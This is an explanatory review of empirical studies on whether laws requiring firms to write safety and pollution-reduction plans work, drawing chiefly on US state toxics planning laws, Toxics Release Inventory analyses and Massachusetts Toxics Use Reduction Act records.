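# Do laws that make firms write safety and environmental plans work? The empirical evidence

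## What planning laws require and why they might work

A planning mandate is a law that requires a firm to analyse its own risks and write a plan for reducing them, or to run a management system for the same purpose. It does not specify the measures the firm must take or the result it must reach. Governments have used such laws for toxic chemicals, food processing, chemical plants, workplaces, ships and pipelines, and since 2025 for the developers of the most capable AI models. Scholars call the wider approach management-based regulation. The main argument for it is that firms know their own operations better than any inspector does, though critics object mainly that firms also decide what goes into the plan.

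### One factory under three kinds of rule

Suppose a factory cleans grease off metal parts in open tanks of solvent. The solvent evaporates, and workers and neighbours breathe it. A technology standard would require the factory to fit a particular device to every tank, such as a cooling coil that condenses the vapour. A performance standard would cap the amount of solvent that may escape, perhaps at 500 kilograms a month, and let the factory choose how to stay under the cap. Both are fixed standards, meaning that the requirement is set in advance and an inspector checks whether the factory meets it.

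Under a planning mandate, a factory that uses solvent has to measure how much it buys and where the solvent goes, list ways of using less (a water-based cleaner, a closed tank, a change earlier in production that leaves less grease on the part), estimate what each would cost, and write down what it intends to do. The mandate doesn't require a particular device or cap releases, so under the weakest of these laws the factory could comply in full and release as much solvent as before.

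Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, classify rules by the stage of a firm's work they target. Planning mandates target the firm's planning, technology standards target its operations, and performance standards target the results for everyone else, such as cleaner air or contaminated food. Coglianese and Lazer argue that the choice among them depends on what the government can find out at reasonable cost. If it can measure results, it should usually regulate them, because firms will then look for the cheapest way to comply. If the firms are much alike and their technology changes slowly, it can work out a good method once and prescribe it to all of them. The case for a planning mandate is strongest where the government can do neither.

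Coglianese and Lazer use food safety as one example. An inspector cannot detect bacteria by looking at a carcass and smelling it, and a laboratory result may arrive after the meat has left the plant. A single prescribed method would also not suit plants whose products range from raw ground beef to meat-topped pizza. The risk of chemical accidents is even harder to measure, since a plant can run badly for years before anything explodes. Coglianese and Lazer claim only that planning mandates are justified in theory, other things being equal, and they leave aside whether the benefits of any given mandate exceed its costs. They also point out that a regulator that can neither measure results nor name the right technology may find it just as hard to recognise good management.

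Lori Bennear of Duke University, who also measured what state planning laws did to factories' toxic releases, asked when a planning mandate reaches a given reduction in risk at lower cost than the alternatives, counting the regulator's costs as well as the firms'. Stavins and Miller (2004), in *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, summarise the conditions that her model yields:

- the regulated firms differ widely from one another;
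- the risk is hard to measure;
- a conventional rule would force the agency to gather a great deal of information;
- there is some uncertainty about how large the risk is.

Coglianese and Lazer also include variety among firms and difficulty of measurement in their account. Uncertainty about the size of the risk is a sensible addition. An agency that does not know how dangerous the solvent is may set the cap far too high or too low, whereas a factory that studies its own solvent use produces some of the missing information. But all four are conditions for lower cost, and a law could meet them and still achieve little if firms had no reason to act on what they found.

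### From a plan to a change in the factory

A legal duty to write a plan can reduce a firm's solvent emissions only through several steps, each of which can fail.

A planning mandate makes a firm search for improvements it might otherwise never look for. Looking for ways to save solvent takes money and engineers' time and may turn up nothing, so a factory may never look even where savings exist. In Coglianese and Lazer's example, a firm that sees a 10% chance of finding a change worth $1 million will spend no more than $100,000 on the search. The mandate makes the firm search anyway, but it cannot easily control how hard the firm searches. A firm may spend as little as it can on the analysis, and it gains nothing by listing a hazard that is expensive to fix and that no inspector would have spotted. Planning is supposed to work because it draws on the firm's inside knowledge, but that knowledge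 also makes it easy for the firm to hide problems.

The search then has to find changes worth making, and advocates of planning laws hope these will both save the firm money and reduce harm. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, report that many of the scholars, officials and business people at a Harvard conference doubted that such changes achieve much. They thought the largest environmental gains need heavy capital investment or a different business strategy, and that planning alone brings about neither. If planning mostly uncovers cheap fixes, its effect should also fade as firms run out of them.

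For a plan to work, somebody with authority has to pay attention to it. A plant manager may learn from a study of solvent use about a cost that nobody had added up before, but managers differ in how much they care. Robert Kagan's research on pulp and paper mills in four countries, which Coglianese and Nash describe, found that firms with committed managers had better environmental records. The managers' commitment, rather than the formal system, may explain those records. If so, ordering reluctant firms to set up the same system would change very little. The conference did not settle this question, which is probably the deepest disagreement about planning mandates.

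When managers have no interest of their own in acting, neighbours, customers or officials who see the firm's figures may press them for an explanation. Some laws do without this pressure by design. Massachusetts, for example, treats companies' toxics plans as proprietary and does not publish them. Even where plans are public, local groups often lack the technical knowledge to judge them. Closer scrutiny can also affect the figures that researchers rely on. According to *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a working paper on state pollution programs, better monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on how well regulators can verify the reports.

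In the last step, the factory acts on its plan by buying the closed tank, or by retraining the crew and continuing to retrain it. A firm that stops after writing the documents has achieved only paper compliance. Some of the conference participants expected the largest effects only when a company next designed a product line or a production process, so a study of the first two or three years would miss them.

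### Laws that stop at the plan and laws that require action

A law may need to compel action as well as planning, depending on what firms are likely to learn from planning. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a firm makes two decisions. It first decides whether to plan by comparing the cost of planning with the payoff it expects. After planning, it knows the actual payoff and decides whether to carry out the plan.

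A firm may not study its operations for possible improvements because it expects the study to cost more than it would gain. If the study would in fact reveal profitable changes, the law only has to require the study, and the firm will make the changes out of self-interest. The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act rests on this theory. It requires plants that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to trace those chemicals through the plant, write a plan for using less and have a state-authorised planner certify it. It does not require them to carry out the plan.

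A firm will not carry out its plan if the useful measures would cost it more than they save, unless the law also penalises inaction. Coglianese and Lazer think the most common case is a firm that has too little reason either to plan or to act. Food processors are an example, because investigators can seldom trace an illness back to one plant. The US food safety rules known as HACCP (hazard analysis and critical control points) therefore require both planning and action. A processor must identify the steps at which it can control contamination, set a limit for each, monitor the limits, keep records and correct any breach.

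Requiring firms to carry out their plans can discourage them from planning well. Suppose the firm with a 10% chance of a $1 million gain from a study also faces a 10% chance that the study will uncover a measure that benefits only the public, which the regulator will make it adopt at a cost of $2 million. The expected value of the study falls from a gain of $100,000 to a loss of $100,000. The firm will not do the study voluntarily, and if the law requires one, it has a reason to do it badly. A regulator that enforces implementation therefore also has to examine the planning, with staff who can tell whether a plan fits the data behind it.

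Planning mandates differ in other ways that affect their results. The Massachusetts statute requires an evaluation of "appropriate" technologies and procedures, while the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule on chemical accidents lists the situations that written instructions must cover, from first start-up to emergency shutdown. Canada approves fish processors' plans in advance, but the United States does not. Some programs let private auditors do the checking, which saves public money but gives auditors a reason to please the firms that pay them. Agencies also combine planning mandates with other rules. The US Department of Agriculture paired HACCP for meat with limits on *Salmonella* and *E. coli*, so a fall in contamination after the rule could be due as much to the limits as to the plans.

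Voluntary programs differ from mandates, although the two can look alike on paper. *Pollution Prevention*, a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that state programs without regulatory powers gave companies more technical help than regulatory programs did, but could not make them plan. Private companies can also impose requirements, as Ford did when it required its suppliers to certify their environmental management under ISO 14001, an international standard. Results from voluntary programs are a poor guide to what a mandate would do, because the participants chose to join. Jason Scott Johnston, whose study Coglianese and Nash summarise, examined an EPA program for metal finishers that began in 1998. More than 300 firms joined and reported lower environmental impacts than in 1992, but many of the improvements had come before the program began.

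### How researchers tell whether a law worked

To tell whether a law caused an improvement, researchers need to know what would have happened to the same firms without it, which nobody can observe. Bennear and Coglianese (2004), in *Evaluating Environmental Policies*, illustrate the problem with Michael Greenstone's study of US counties that faced stricter air pollution rules because they had failed a federal air quality standard. Sulphur dioxide fell faster in those counties than elsewhere, but once Greenstone allowed for income, employment, population and other differences between the counties, the effect of the stricter rules was small and generally not statistically significant.

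Greenstone's counties also illustrate selection, the bias that arises when the firms or places under a rule already differed from those used for comparison. Assigning a law to firms by lottery would remove this bias, but legislatures do not assign laws that way. States that pass planning laws may have larger factories, or voters who care more about pollution. Researchers can adjust for factory size because they can measure it, but they cannot adjust directly for unmeasured differences, such as a manager's commitment.

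Researchers usually address that problem with difference-in-differences, which compares the change at regulated factories with the change at unregulated ones. Suppose factories in a state with a planning law released 100 tonnes of solvent each before the law and 70 after it, while factories in a neighbouring state without one went from 80 to 65. Releases fell by 30 tonnes at the regulated factories and by 15 at the others, so the method attributes the difference, a reduction of 15 tonnes per factory, to the law. Looking only at the regulated factories would credit the law with all 30 tonnes, while comparing the two states only in the later year would suggest that the law did harm, because the regulated factories still released 5 tonnes more than the others.

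The method cancels any difference between the groups that stays constant over time, even if nobody has measured it. It assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the law, and the estimate depends on whether "equally" means in tonnes or in per cent. The unregulated factories cut their releases by about 19%. If the regulated factories had cut theirs by the same percentage without the law, they would have released about 81 tonnes, and the estimated reduction due to the law would be 11 tonnes instead of 15.

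Regression to the mean is the tendency for an unusually bad year to be followed by a more ordinary one, even if nobody intervenes. A plant that averages ten injuries a year will have some years with fifteen. If a regulator inspects it after such a year, the next count will probably be nearer ten, and the inspection will seem to have prevented five injuries. Evaluations of planning laws can make the same error because the laws often follow disasters. The US rules on chemical accidents came after the 1984 gas release at Bhopal in India, which killed more than 2,000 people. A study that uses the period just before such a law as its baseline may start from an unusually high number of accidents, and a comparison group helps only if its own baseline was equally unusual.

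All these methods need data from before the law took effect and from firms it doesn't cover. Bennear and Coglianese note that much environmental data exists only because a regulation requires it, so the data begin when the regulation does and cover only the firms it regulates. State toxics planning laws are a partial exception, because the Toxics Release Inventory, a separate federal database, collects yearly reports of toxic releases from industrial plants in every state.

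### The main laws

Coglianese and Lazer describe the toxics, chemical accident and food rules listed in the table below. The table gives the year each rule was adopted, except for the California and shipping rules, where it gives the year the duty began. OSHA is the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration.

| Law | Year | Who must plan | What they must plan | Is carrying it out compulsory? |
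|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act | 1989 | Plants using large quantities of toxic chemicals | Ways to use less of them | No |
| California Injury and Illness Prevention Program rule | 1991 | Nearly all employers in the state | How to find and correct workplace hazards | Yes |
| OSHA process safety management rule | 1992 | Sites with more than a set quantity of highly hazardous chemicals | Hazard analysis and operating procedures for each process | Yes |
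| EPA risk management rule | 1996 | Sites using listed toxic or flammable chemicals | Prevention of accidental releases and emergency response | Yes |
| US HACCP rules | 1995 (seafood), 1996 (meat and poultry) | Food processors | Control of contamination at critical steps | Yes |
| International Safety Management Code | 1998 (passenger ships, tankers, bulk carriers), 2002 (most other cargo ships) | Companies operating ships on international voyages | A safety management system for company and ship | Yes |
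| US pipeline integrity management rules | 2000 (hazardous liquids), 2003 (gas transmission) | Operators of pipelines near populated or otherwise sensitive areas | Risk assessment, inspection and repair of the line | Yes |

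## Comparisons of factories across US states

Fourteen US states adopted planning mandates for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. Researchers have used the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) to compare factories in those states with factories elsewhere. In the main comparison, factories under planning laws cut their releases by 30% more than other factories did. That is a large effect for laws that let firms choose their own measures, though there is some reason to think the true effect is smaller.

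### Fourteen states with planning laws

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to test whether the laws changed what plants did. She looked at the total weight of toxic chemicals each plant released, how many chemicals it reported to the TRI, and whether it engaged in source reduction, which means using or creating less of a hazardous substance instead of treating it afterwards.

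Researchers usually make such a comparison with a regression, an equation that divides each plant's releases into parts with different causes. The standard form is:

releases(i,t) = a(i) + g(t) + b × law(i,t) + c × controls(i,t) + error(i,t)

Here i stands for the plant and t for the year. Each plant has a constant, a(i), that accounts for anything about it that never changes, such as its location, and each year has a constant, g(t), that accounts for anything that affected all plants alike, such as a national recession. The variable law(i,t) equals 1 if a planning law covered the plant in that year and 0 if not, so b is the difference-in-differences estimate of the law's effect. The controls are measured characteristics that change over time or differ between states. According to Stavins and Miller, Bennear's controls included the environmental preferences of each state's residents, other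 regulations, and features of the plant and the firm that owned it.

Plants under planning laws cut their releases by more pounds than other plants and were more likely to engage in source reduction. Bennear's abstract reports no effect on the number of chemicals disclosed. Coglianese and Nash put the extra reduction at nearly 60,000 pounds (about 27 tonnes), and Stavins and Miller put it at 30%.

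A reduction "30% more" than another can mean two things. If the unregulated plants cut their releases by 20%, the regulated ones may have cut theirs by 26% (1.3 times as much) or by 50% (30 percentage points more). The 60,000-pound figure fits the second reading better, if it is annual. Bui and Kapon (2011), in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, studied manufacturing plants that released about 197,000 pounds a year on average, and 30% of that is about 60,000 pounds. For such a plant, the difference between a 20% cut and a 26% cut would be only about 12,000 pounds. The match is only suggestive, because Coglianese and Nash give neither a period nor a margin of error for the 60,000 pounds, and Bennear's plants may have been smaller on average.

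An average in pounds also gives most weight to the largest polluters. In Bui and Kapon's data, the standard deviation of annual releases is more than six times the average, so big cuts at a few very large plants could produce an average cut of 60,000 pounds even if the typical plant changed little. Stavins and Miller also expect an uneven effect. They reason from economics that plants able to cut releases cheaply will act on what they learn from planning, while plants with high costs will do no more than before. They count this as an advantage, since the reductions happen where they cost least.

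Besides planning, the 14 laws required plants to file public reports on their progress, and four states required them to disclose each year how much of each toxic chemical they used. Stavins and Miller think the progress reports may have helped by making it easier to compare plants in the same industry. Bennear's estimate covers all these requirements together, so it can't be used to separate out how much plants would have done if they had only written plans and kept them private.

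Most of the comparison plants, which had no planning mandate, were also in states with some other program against pollution. Bui and Kapon count 48 states that had some kind of pollution prevention program by May 1991, and most of these offered help or charged fees without requiring plans. Bennear's comparison is therefore more useful to a legislature choosing between a mandate and a voluntary program, but less useful for estimating the effect of a mandate where there was no program before.

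### Whether the planning states were already different

Bennear's control for residents' preferences reduces selection bias only as far as researchers can measure them, and the constant for each plant removes only permanent differences between plants. Neither corrects the bias that would arise if factories in the 14 states were already reducing their releases at a different rate from factories elsewhere.

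Researchers normally check for this by testing whether the regulated plants were already improving faster than other plants before the law began. The TRI allows only a weak check. Bui and Kapon note that researchers distrust the figures for 1987, the inventory's first year, so usable data begin in 1988. That leaves only two earlier years to examine for a state that adopted its law in 1990. Stavins and Miller list Bennear's controls but mention no test of earlier trends.

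The bias could also make the laws look less effective than they were. There is some evidence that, between 1996 and 2005, pulp and paper mills in states with less political support for strict regulation had higher toxic releases but reduced them faster. If the same was true of factories generally in the early 1990s, the comparison plants were catching up with the others, and Bennear's estimate of the laws' effect is too low.

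The precision of the estimate also depends on the number of laws. The sample has 31,000 plants, but only 14 states adopted a law. If a recession hit one of those states just after its law began, thousands of plants would cut their output and releases together. Treating each of those plants as independent evidence would make the margin of error far too small.

### Programs that mostly offered help

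Bui and Kapon used the same TRI data to study six other types of state program. Each observation in their data is one plant in one year. Technical assistance, such as hotlines and site visits, covered 65% of observations, penalties for failing to report covered 63%, fees for filing TRI reports 61%, grants 43%, educational seminars 20% and awards 11%. None of these programs requires firms to write a plan, so the study does not directly test planning laws. It is still useful here because it shows how much estimates from the TRI depend on method.

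Bui and Kapon studied 6,486 manufacturing plants that reported to the TRI every year from 1988 to 2003, and kept only chemicals whose reporting rules did not change in that period. Their equation resembles the one above, but it uses the logarithm of releases, so effects are roughly percentages and a huge plant counts no more than a small one. It also includes the federal grant money each state received in the previous year and measures of how much ideas might have spread between states.

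They ran the analysis twice, once for all releases and once without air releases regulated under the Clean Air Act, which made up 51% of the total by weight. The second version matters because the federal government was tightening controls on toxic air pollutants in the same years. The table gives the estimated effect of a state program, with its standard error in brackets. An estimate less than about two standard errors from zero could easily be due to chance.

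| Plants in | All releases | Releases outside the Clean Air Act |
|---|---|---|
| All states | −0.108 (0.038), a fall of about 10% | −0.177 (0.048), a fall of about 16% |
| States that adopted before 1990 | −0.281 (0.060), about 24% | −0.232 (0.081), about 21% |
| States that adopted after 1990 | −0.093 (0.175), about 9% | −0.096 (0.186), about 9% |

Bui and Kapon summarise the effect as an 11% to 15% reduction in releases, but the margin of error for all releases in all states runs from about 3% to 17%. These regression estimates are much smaller than the difference in a simple before-and-after comparison, where average releases were 31% lower after a state adopted a program. Federal grants had a separate effect, with each additional $100,000 to a state followed by a fall of 1% to 1.5% in the average plant's releases.

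Bui and Kapon found no statistically significant effect in states that adopted after 1990, though the programs there may still have had one. The estimates are close to the figure for all plants, but the data are so noisy that the result for all releases is compatible with anything from a fall of about 35% to a rise of 28%.

The estimate for the early states looks much stronger, at more than 20%, but it calls for caution because it relies on very little data from before adoption. The data begin in 1988, so a state that adopted a program before 1990 can supply at most one earlier year. The early states have 1,692 observations from before adoption and 57,409 from after it. Their mean releases were 0.7% higher after adoption, and releases outside the Clean Air Act were 69% higher. These increases can be consistent with the fall estimated by the regression, because the averages cover different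 sets of plants before and after adoption, while the regression compares each plant with itself.

Bui and Kapon tried to rule out coincidence by repeating the analysis as if every program had begun a year earlier. The estimated effect was near zero (0.015, with a standard error of 0.049), which they take as reassurance, but the result is rather puzzling. If the programs reduced releases from the true date onward, a date set one year too early should still pick up most of the reduction, because nearly all the years after the false date also follow the true one. The fact that the effect disappears suggests that the main estimate depends heavily on the first year or two of data. In a state that adopted in 1989, moving the date back to 1988 leaves no earlier year for comparison.

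Eleven states had set statewide goals for cutting toxic releases or hazardous waste, typically by 30% to 80%, with no penalty for missing them. Total reported releases in those states rose by about 17% after they adopted the goals and rose further after the deadline. Bui and Kapon call the result unexpected and suspect that it reflects the Clean Air Act chemicals and the small number of states. When they excluded those chemicals, they found no rise, but also no statistically significant fall across the 11 states as a group.

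Bui and Kapon make a stronger case that the timing of adoption did not depend on factories' releases. If states had adopted programs because their factories reported unusually large releases, regression to the mean could explain the later fall. But 27 states already had programs when the first reliable TRI figures came out in October 1990. Legislators could have known about their polluting factories from other sources, so Bui and Kapon also ran a statistical test that uses state debt, relative to state revenue, to predict adoption. They found no sign that adoption depended on unmeasured influences on releases, although the test assumes that state debt does not itself affect pollution.

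### Ideas that cross state lines

If a factory in a state with a program learns a cheap way to save solvent, a competitor elsewhere may copy it. The competitor's releases then fall too, so comparing the two plants understates the program's effect. To measure this possible spillover, Bui and Kapon calculated, for each plant, the share of plants in the same industry in other states that had access to technical assistance or seminars.

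A rise of 10 percentage points in that share was associated with a fall of about 10% in a plant's total releases and about 18% in its releases not covered by the Clean Air Act. Programs in neighbouring states mattered much less, which suggests that ideas spread more within industries than between neighbouring states. The effect on releases not covered by the Act faded over time. Bui and Kapon conclude that studies which ignore such spillovers will seriously underestimate the programs' effects.

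If they are right, Bennear's estimate is also too low, since some of her comparison plants would have borrowed ideas from plants that had to plan. But the estimated spillover is suspiciously large. Releases outside the Clean Air Act fell by about 20% over the 16 years, so a small change in the share of plants with access to help would account for almost all of the decline. The equation has a constant for each industry and each year, but it doesn't account for some industries changing faster than others. If an industry was replacing old equipment in the years when assistance programs spread, the estimated effect of the programs would include the effect of the new equipment.

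### When states adopt at different times

The states in both studies adopted their programs in different years. Until the late 2010s most economists considered this a strength, because an unrelated event in any one year would coincide with adoption in only a few states. Econometricians have since shown that staggered adoption can also bias the estimate, because an ordinary regression uses some plants already under a program as the comparison group for plants that come under one later.

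Suppose two states have identical factories that each release 100 tonnes of solvent a year. The first state adopts a planning law in 1989, and releases fall by 10 tonnes a year as factories carry out their plans, to 90 tonnes in 1989, 80 in 1990 and 70 in 1991. The second state adopts the same law in 1991, and releases there fall from 100 tonnes in 1990 to 90 in 1991. The law cut releases in the second state by 10 tonnes that year. But releases in the first state also fell by 10 tonnes between 1990 and 1991, so using that state as the comparison gives an estimated effect of zero.

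The comparison can also overstate the law's effect. If the first state's factories had lost interest in their plans and gone back up from 80 tonnes to 85, the law in the second state would appear to have saved 15 tonnes. This could plausibly happen under planning laws if factories let their efforts lapse once the cheap improvements run out.

Bui and Kapon's study is badly exposed to this problem. Because 48 states had some kind of program by May 1991 and only Nebraska adopted one after 1992, almost every comparison in the later years is between plants in states that already had programs. A modern reanalysis would compare plants only with those in states that had not yet adopted a program, and almost no such plants would remain after 1992. Bennear's design should be less affected, since most states never adopted a planning mandate during the period and their plants could serve as a comparison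 group throughout. The size of the bias in her estimate depends on how much weight the regression gave to comparisons among plants in the 14 states that did adopt one.

### What one project achieves

These estimates can also be judged against the effect of a typical change at a plant. *The Impact of Pollution Prevention on Toxic Environmental Releases* (Ranson, Cox and colleagues, 2015) examined 334,000 source reduction projects that 21,550 plants carried out between 1991 and 2012. The projects ranged from better labelling of stored chemicals to new raw materials and redesigned production lines.

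To estimate what would have happened without a project, they compared the targeted chemical with other chemicals at the same plant, which removes the effect of changes in the plant's output. They also compared it with the same chemical at other plants in the same industry, which removes the effect of new technology or regulation that reached the whole industry. They treated every year as a separate experiment and followed each chemical for five years before a project and five years from its start.

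The average project reduced releases of the targeted chemical by 9% to 16% in the year the plant carried it out. Changes to raw materials had a large effect, but Ranson and colleagues detected no effect from better inventory control. They estimate that all the projects since 1991 together prevented 5 billion to 14 billion pounds of toxic releases.

These figures help check whether Bennear's result is plausible. If each project cuts a chemical's releases by 16%, two successive projects cut them by about 29%. If each project cuts them by 9%, it takes nearly four to achieve the same reduction. So to reduce an average plant's releases by 30%, a planning law would have to cause two to four additional projects for every chemical the plant releases. That seems like a lot for a law that may require only a plan and a progress report. Bui and Kapon's 11% to 15% reduction would require only about one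 additional project per chemical.

The check is rough, partly because projects may achieve larger reductions in later years than in their first. Bennear also measured pounds, so a few highly successful projects at very large plants could account for much of her effect, while Ranson and colleagues estimated an average percentage across all plants and chemicals. Selection affects their figures too, since plants choose which chemicals to target and probably start with the easiest to reduce. A law that forced plants to target harder ones as well might get less from each project.

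Substitution is another difficulty. When a plant replaces one toxic solvent with another, releases of the old one fall and those of the new one rise. If the new solvent is among the comparison chemicals, the estimate overstates the project's benefit because it counts both changes as benefits. The comparison with other plants in the same industry avoids this double counting but still misses the harm from the new solvent.

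### Reported pounds and actual harm

Bennear's main result and Bui and Kapon's are both about the weight of chemicals released. Weight is a poor measure of danger, because a pound of one substance may do far more harm than a pound of another. A factory that replaces 1,000 pounds of a mild solvent with 100 pounds of a potent carcinogen has cut its releases by 90% but may have made its neighbours less safe. We can't tell from either result whether planning laws or assistance programs reduced illness.

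The plants also estimate and report their own releases, and Bui and Kapon's results for individual programs suggest that this affects the data. Filing fees were associated with a rise of roughly 22% in total reported releases, and penalties for not reporting were associated with a fall of about 23%. A filing fee is unlikely to make a factory pollute more. Bui and Kapon suggest that plants changed what they reported in response to closer scrutiny, and they found the effect almost entirely among Clean Air Act chemicals, which regulators can verify more easily. Technical assistance, which gives plants no obvious reason to alter their reports, was associated with a fall of about 20% in releases of chemicals not covered by the Clean Air Act.

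A planning law could change reports in the same way. A factory that tracks its solvent carefully for the first time may find losses it had never counted, and its reported releases will rise even though its actual releases have not changed. That would hide part of the law's benefit. But if a factory cuts its use of a chemical to just below the reporting threshold, it no longer has to report, and its remaining releases drop out of the data as if they had stopped.

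Other government programs add to the uncertainty. From 1991, EPA invited more than 5,000 companies to join 33/50, a voluntary program to halve releases of 17 priority chemicals by 1995. Those chemicals made up about a quarter of the releases in Bui and Kapon's sample. Companies met the target a year early, but researchers using TRI data disagree about whether the program was the cause. Bui and Kapon list two studies that found a significant effect and two that did not. They also found that the TRI mislabeled many chemicals regulated under the Clean Air Act. All 17 priority chemicals fell under the Act, but the inventory marked only two of them. Any earlier study that relied on those labels to separate the Act's effects from a state program's would have included some of the Act's effects in its estimate for the state program.

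### Fixed standards under the same scrutiny

The evidence for fixed standards is often not much better, so these weaknesses count less heavily against planning laws. EPA's air toxics rules, for example, are fixed standards with limits based on what the best-controlled plants in an industry already achieve. According to *Retrospective Analyses Are Hard*, an article on those rules, it is difficult to measure what such rules accomplished because data on individual plants are scarce and it is hard to establish what the plants would have done without the rule. EPA had both problems when it looked back at the costs of five of its own regulations.

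EPA's 1998 rule for pulp and paper mills covered both air and water pollution. Chloroform releases from the mills fell by about 99%, but much of the fall came earlier in the 1990s, before the rule took effect. Mills may have been preparing for a rule they knew was coming, or responding to customers and other regulations. How much credit the rule deserves depends largely on which explanation is right. Reductions in some other air pollutants were smaller than EPA had predicted.

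Regulation can work by closing dirtier plants, as it did in chlorine manufacturing. Stavins and Miller report on research that followed chlorine plants from 1976 to 2001, as the industry moved to a cleaner process. Environmental regulation sped up the change because rules on the industries that used chlorine reduced demand for it, and older, dirtier plants closed. It did not lead existing plants to convert. Plants that had to report to the TRI were no more likely than others to adopt the cleaner process or to close. Bui and Kapon's sample contains only plants that reported every year for 16 years, so it could not have detected closures caused by state programs.

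*Flexible Environmental Regulation*, a later review by Bennear and Coglianese, is more cautious about the whole field than Bennear's 2007 result might suggest. The review covers planning mandates along with emissions trading and voluntary programs, and finds that many of these approaches work sometimes and to some degree. The gains are often small, and in some cases only potential, and the review leaves open whether they justify wider use.

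## Company records under the Massachusetts toxics law

The TRI records how much of a chemical a factory releases but not how much it uses. Massachusetts has collected both figures since 1990 under its Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989. Plants there have reported large and continuing falls in use, waste and releases for more than 30 years. It is much less clear how much the law contributed to these falls, because there are no figures on use from before the law and many plants stopped reporting when they closed or dropped below the reporting thresholds.

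### What plants must do

The law covers manufacturers and some other businesses, such as power plants, chemical distributors and industrial laundries, if they have at least ten full-time employees and use enough of a listed chemical. Massachusetts General Laws' *Threshold Amounts for Toxic or Hazardous Substances* (2021) sets the threshold at 25,000 pounds a year for a plant that makes or processes an ordinary listed chemical. The threshold is 10,000 pounds for a plant that uses the chemical in another way, such as to clean metal, and 1,000 pounds for chemicals the state classes as higher hazards. It is 100 pounds or less for a few toxic substances that build up in living things, such as lead and mercury.

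Every year a plant reports how much of each chemical it used, shipped in its products, turned into byproduct and released. Byproduct is waste measured before treatment, so a plant can't lower the figure by fitting a filter to its chimney. The plant also pays a fee based on how many chemicals it uses and how many people it employs.

Every two years, the plant consults its employees, writes its plan and works out which measures would save it money. A state-certified planner approves the plan. Some planners may work for only one plant, while others work for many. Plants do not send their plans to the state, but the state audits several plans a year. Plants do not have to carry out the measures. Under amendments passed in 2006, a plant that has completed several rounds of planning can instead plan to save energy or water or to reduce solid waste.

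The fees fund a state office that gives free, confidential advice to plants that want to reduce their use of toxic chemicals. They also fund the Toxics Use Reduction Institute at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, which trains planners, tests safer cleaning products and awards grants. *Program assessment at the 20 year mark* (Massey, 2011) describes a study by the advice office, which found that companies cut their toxics use by an average of 9% more after a visit than before it. Companies that want advice may have been about to cut back anyway, but the help could account for some of the reductions that people credit to planning.

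### The official reductions

The latest figures, for 2024, come from the Massachusetts Department of Environmental Protection's *Toxics Use Reduction Information Release* (2026). That year, 425 plants reported using 130 of the more than 1,700 listed chemicals. Since 1990, total reported use has fallen from 1.2 billion pounds to 561 million, byproduct from 127 million to 57 million, and on-site releases from 21 million to 1.8 million.

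These totals are a poor measure of progress because the reporting rules have changed. In 2007, for example, the state raised the threshold for some chemicals, and the number of chemical reports fell by about a quarter. The department therefore tracks "core groups", the industries and chemicals that the law covered on the same terms throughout a period.

The department also adjusts for production. In its example, a factory makes 1,000 machine parts and creates 100 pounds of byproduct one year, then makes 900 parts and creates 80 pounds the next. Byproduct falls by 20%, but partly because the factory made fewer parts. To remove this effect, the department divides the 80 pounds by the production ratio of 0.9, which gives 89 pounds, a fall of 11%. When production rises, the adjustment makes the reduction larger. Byproduct in the 2007 core group fell from 75 million pounds to 51 million by 2024,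 while production rose by 63%. Dividing 51 million by 1.63 gives 31 million, so the official reduction is 59% instead of 33%.

The table gives adjusted reductions, with unadjusted reductions in brackets. The figures for 1990 to 2005 are those Massey cites. She gives none for byproduct, but the department reports that the state met its first target, a 50% cut in byproduct, within the program's first decade.

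| Period | Change in production | Use | Byproduct | On-site releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2005 | Rose | −40% (−35%) | n/a | −91% (−90%) |
| 2000–2024 | +59% | −80% (−68%) | −77% (−64%) | −93% (−89%) |
| 2007–2024 | +63% | −71% (−53%) | −59% (−33%) | −84% (−74%) |

Between 2007 and 2024, the amount of waste that plants sent elsewhere for treatment, recycling or disposal rose by 6% before adjustment, while releases at the plants themselves fell by 74%.

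The adjustment for production is less reliable than it looks. Massey, citing the state's figures at the time, reports that use fell by 37% from 2000 to 2008, or by 20% after adjustment, which implies that production dropped by about a fifth. The department's current tables for the same years show production rising by 7% and use falling by 32%, or by 36% after adjustment. The core group has changed a little since Massey wrote, but the unadjusted falls are similar, so most of the disagreement must come from the production figures. The unadjusted reductions are probably safer to quote.

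### Plants that drop below the threshold

Suppose a plant cuts its solvent use from 10,500 pounds a year to 9,900, and the reporting threshold is 10,000. Its use has fallen by 600 pounds, or about 6%, but the state's reported total falls by the full 10,500 because the plant no longer has to report the solvent. If 2,000 pounds used to evaporate each year, roughly 1,900 probably still do, unreported. The plant also no longer owes a fee or a plan for that solvent, so it has good reason to aim for just under the threshold.

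In *What do we really know?*, Bennear (2008) used the Massachusetts records to estimate how much this matters. In about 3,750 cases between 1990 and 1999, a plant reported a chemical one year and not the next. The state's form has an optional question about the reason, which plants answered in about a third of cases. In two-thirds of those answers, the plant said it still used the chemical but in an amount below the threshold. When a plant gave no answer, Bennear predicted one from its industry, its releases, the year, and how far its use had been above the threshold.

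Nobody knows how much these plants released after they stopped reporting, so she estimated the fall in on-site releases from 1990 to 1999 under three assumptions. If the plants released nothing, which is what simply adding up the reports assumes, releases fell by 76%. If they kept releasing as much as in their last report, releases fell by only 43%. If their releases kept declining at the average rate for reported releases, the fall was 68%.

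Bennear's main result, that up to 40% of the observed decline may come from plants that stopped reporting, rests on the second assumption and is therefore an upper limit. Under the third assumption, the share is about 10% for on-site releases and about a third when waste sent off site is included. Counting only the plants that gave the threshold as their reason for stopping lowers the upper limit to about 17%. The second assumption has some support, since in 287 cases a plant later rose above the threshold and began reporting again, with releases on average 796 pounds higher than in its last report before it stopped. But those plants stayed near the threshold and may not resemble the ones that stopped reporting permanently.

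The error is worse for comparisons between plants. Bennear found that officials who sorted plants into four equal groups by reported releases could put up to 45% of them in the wrong group. The mistakes were most common among the plants that looked cleanest.

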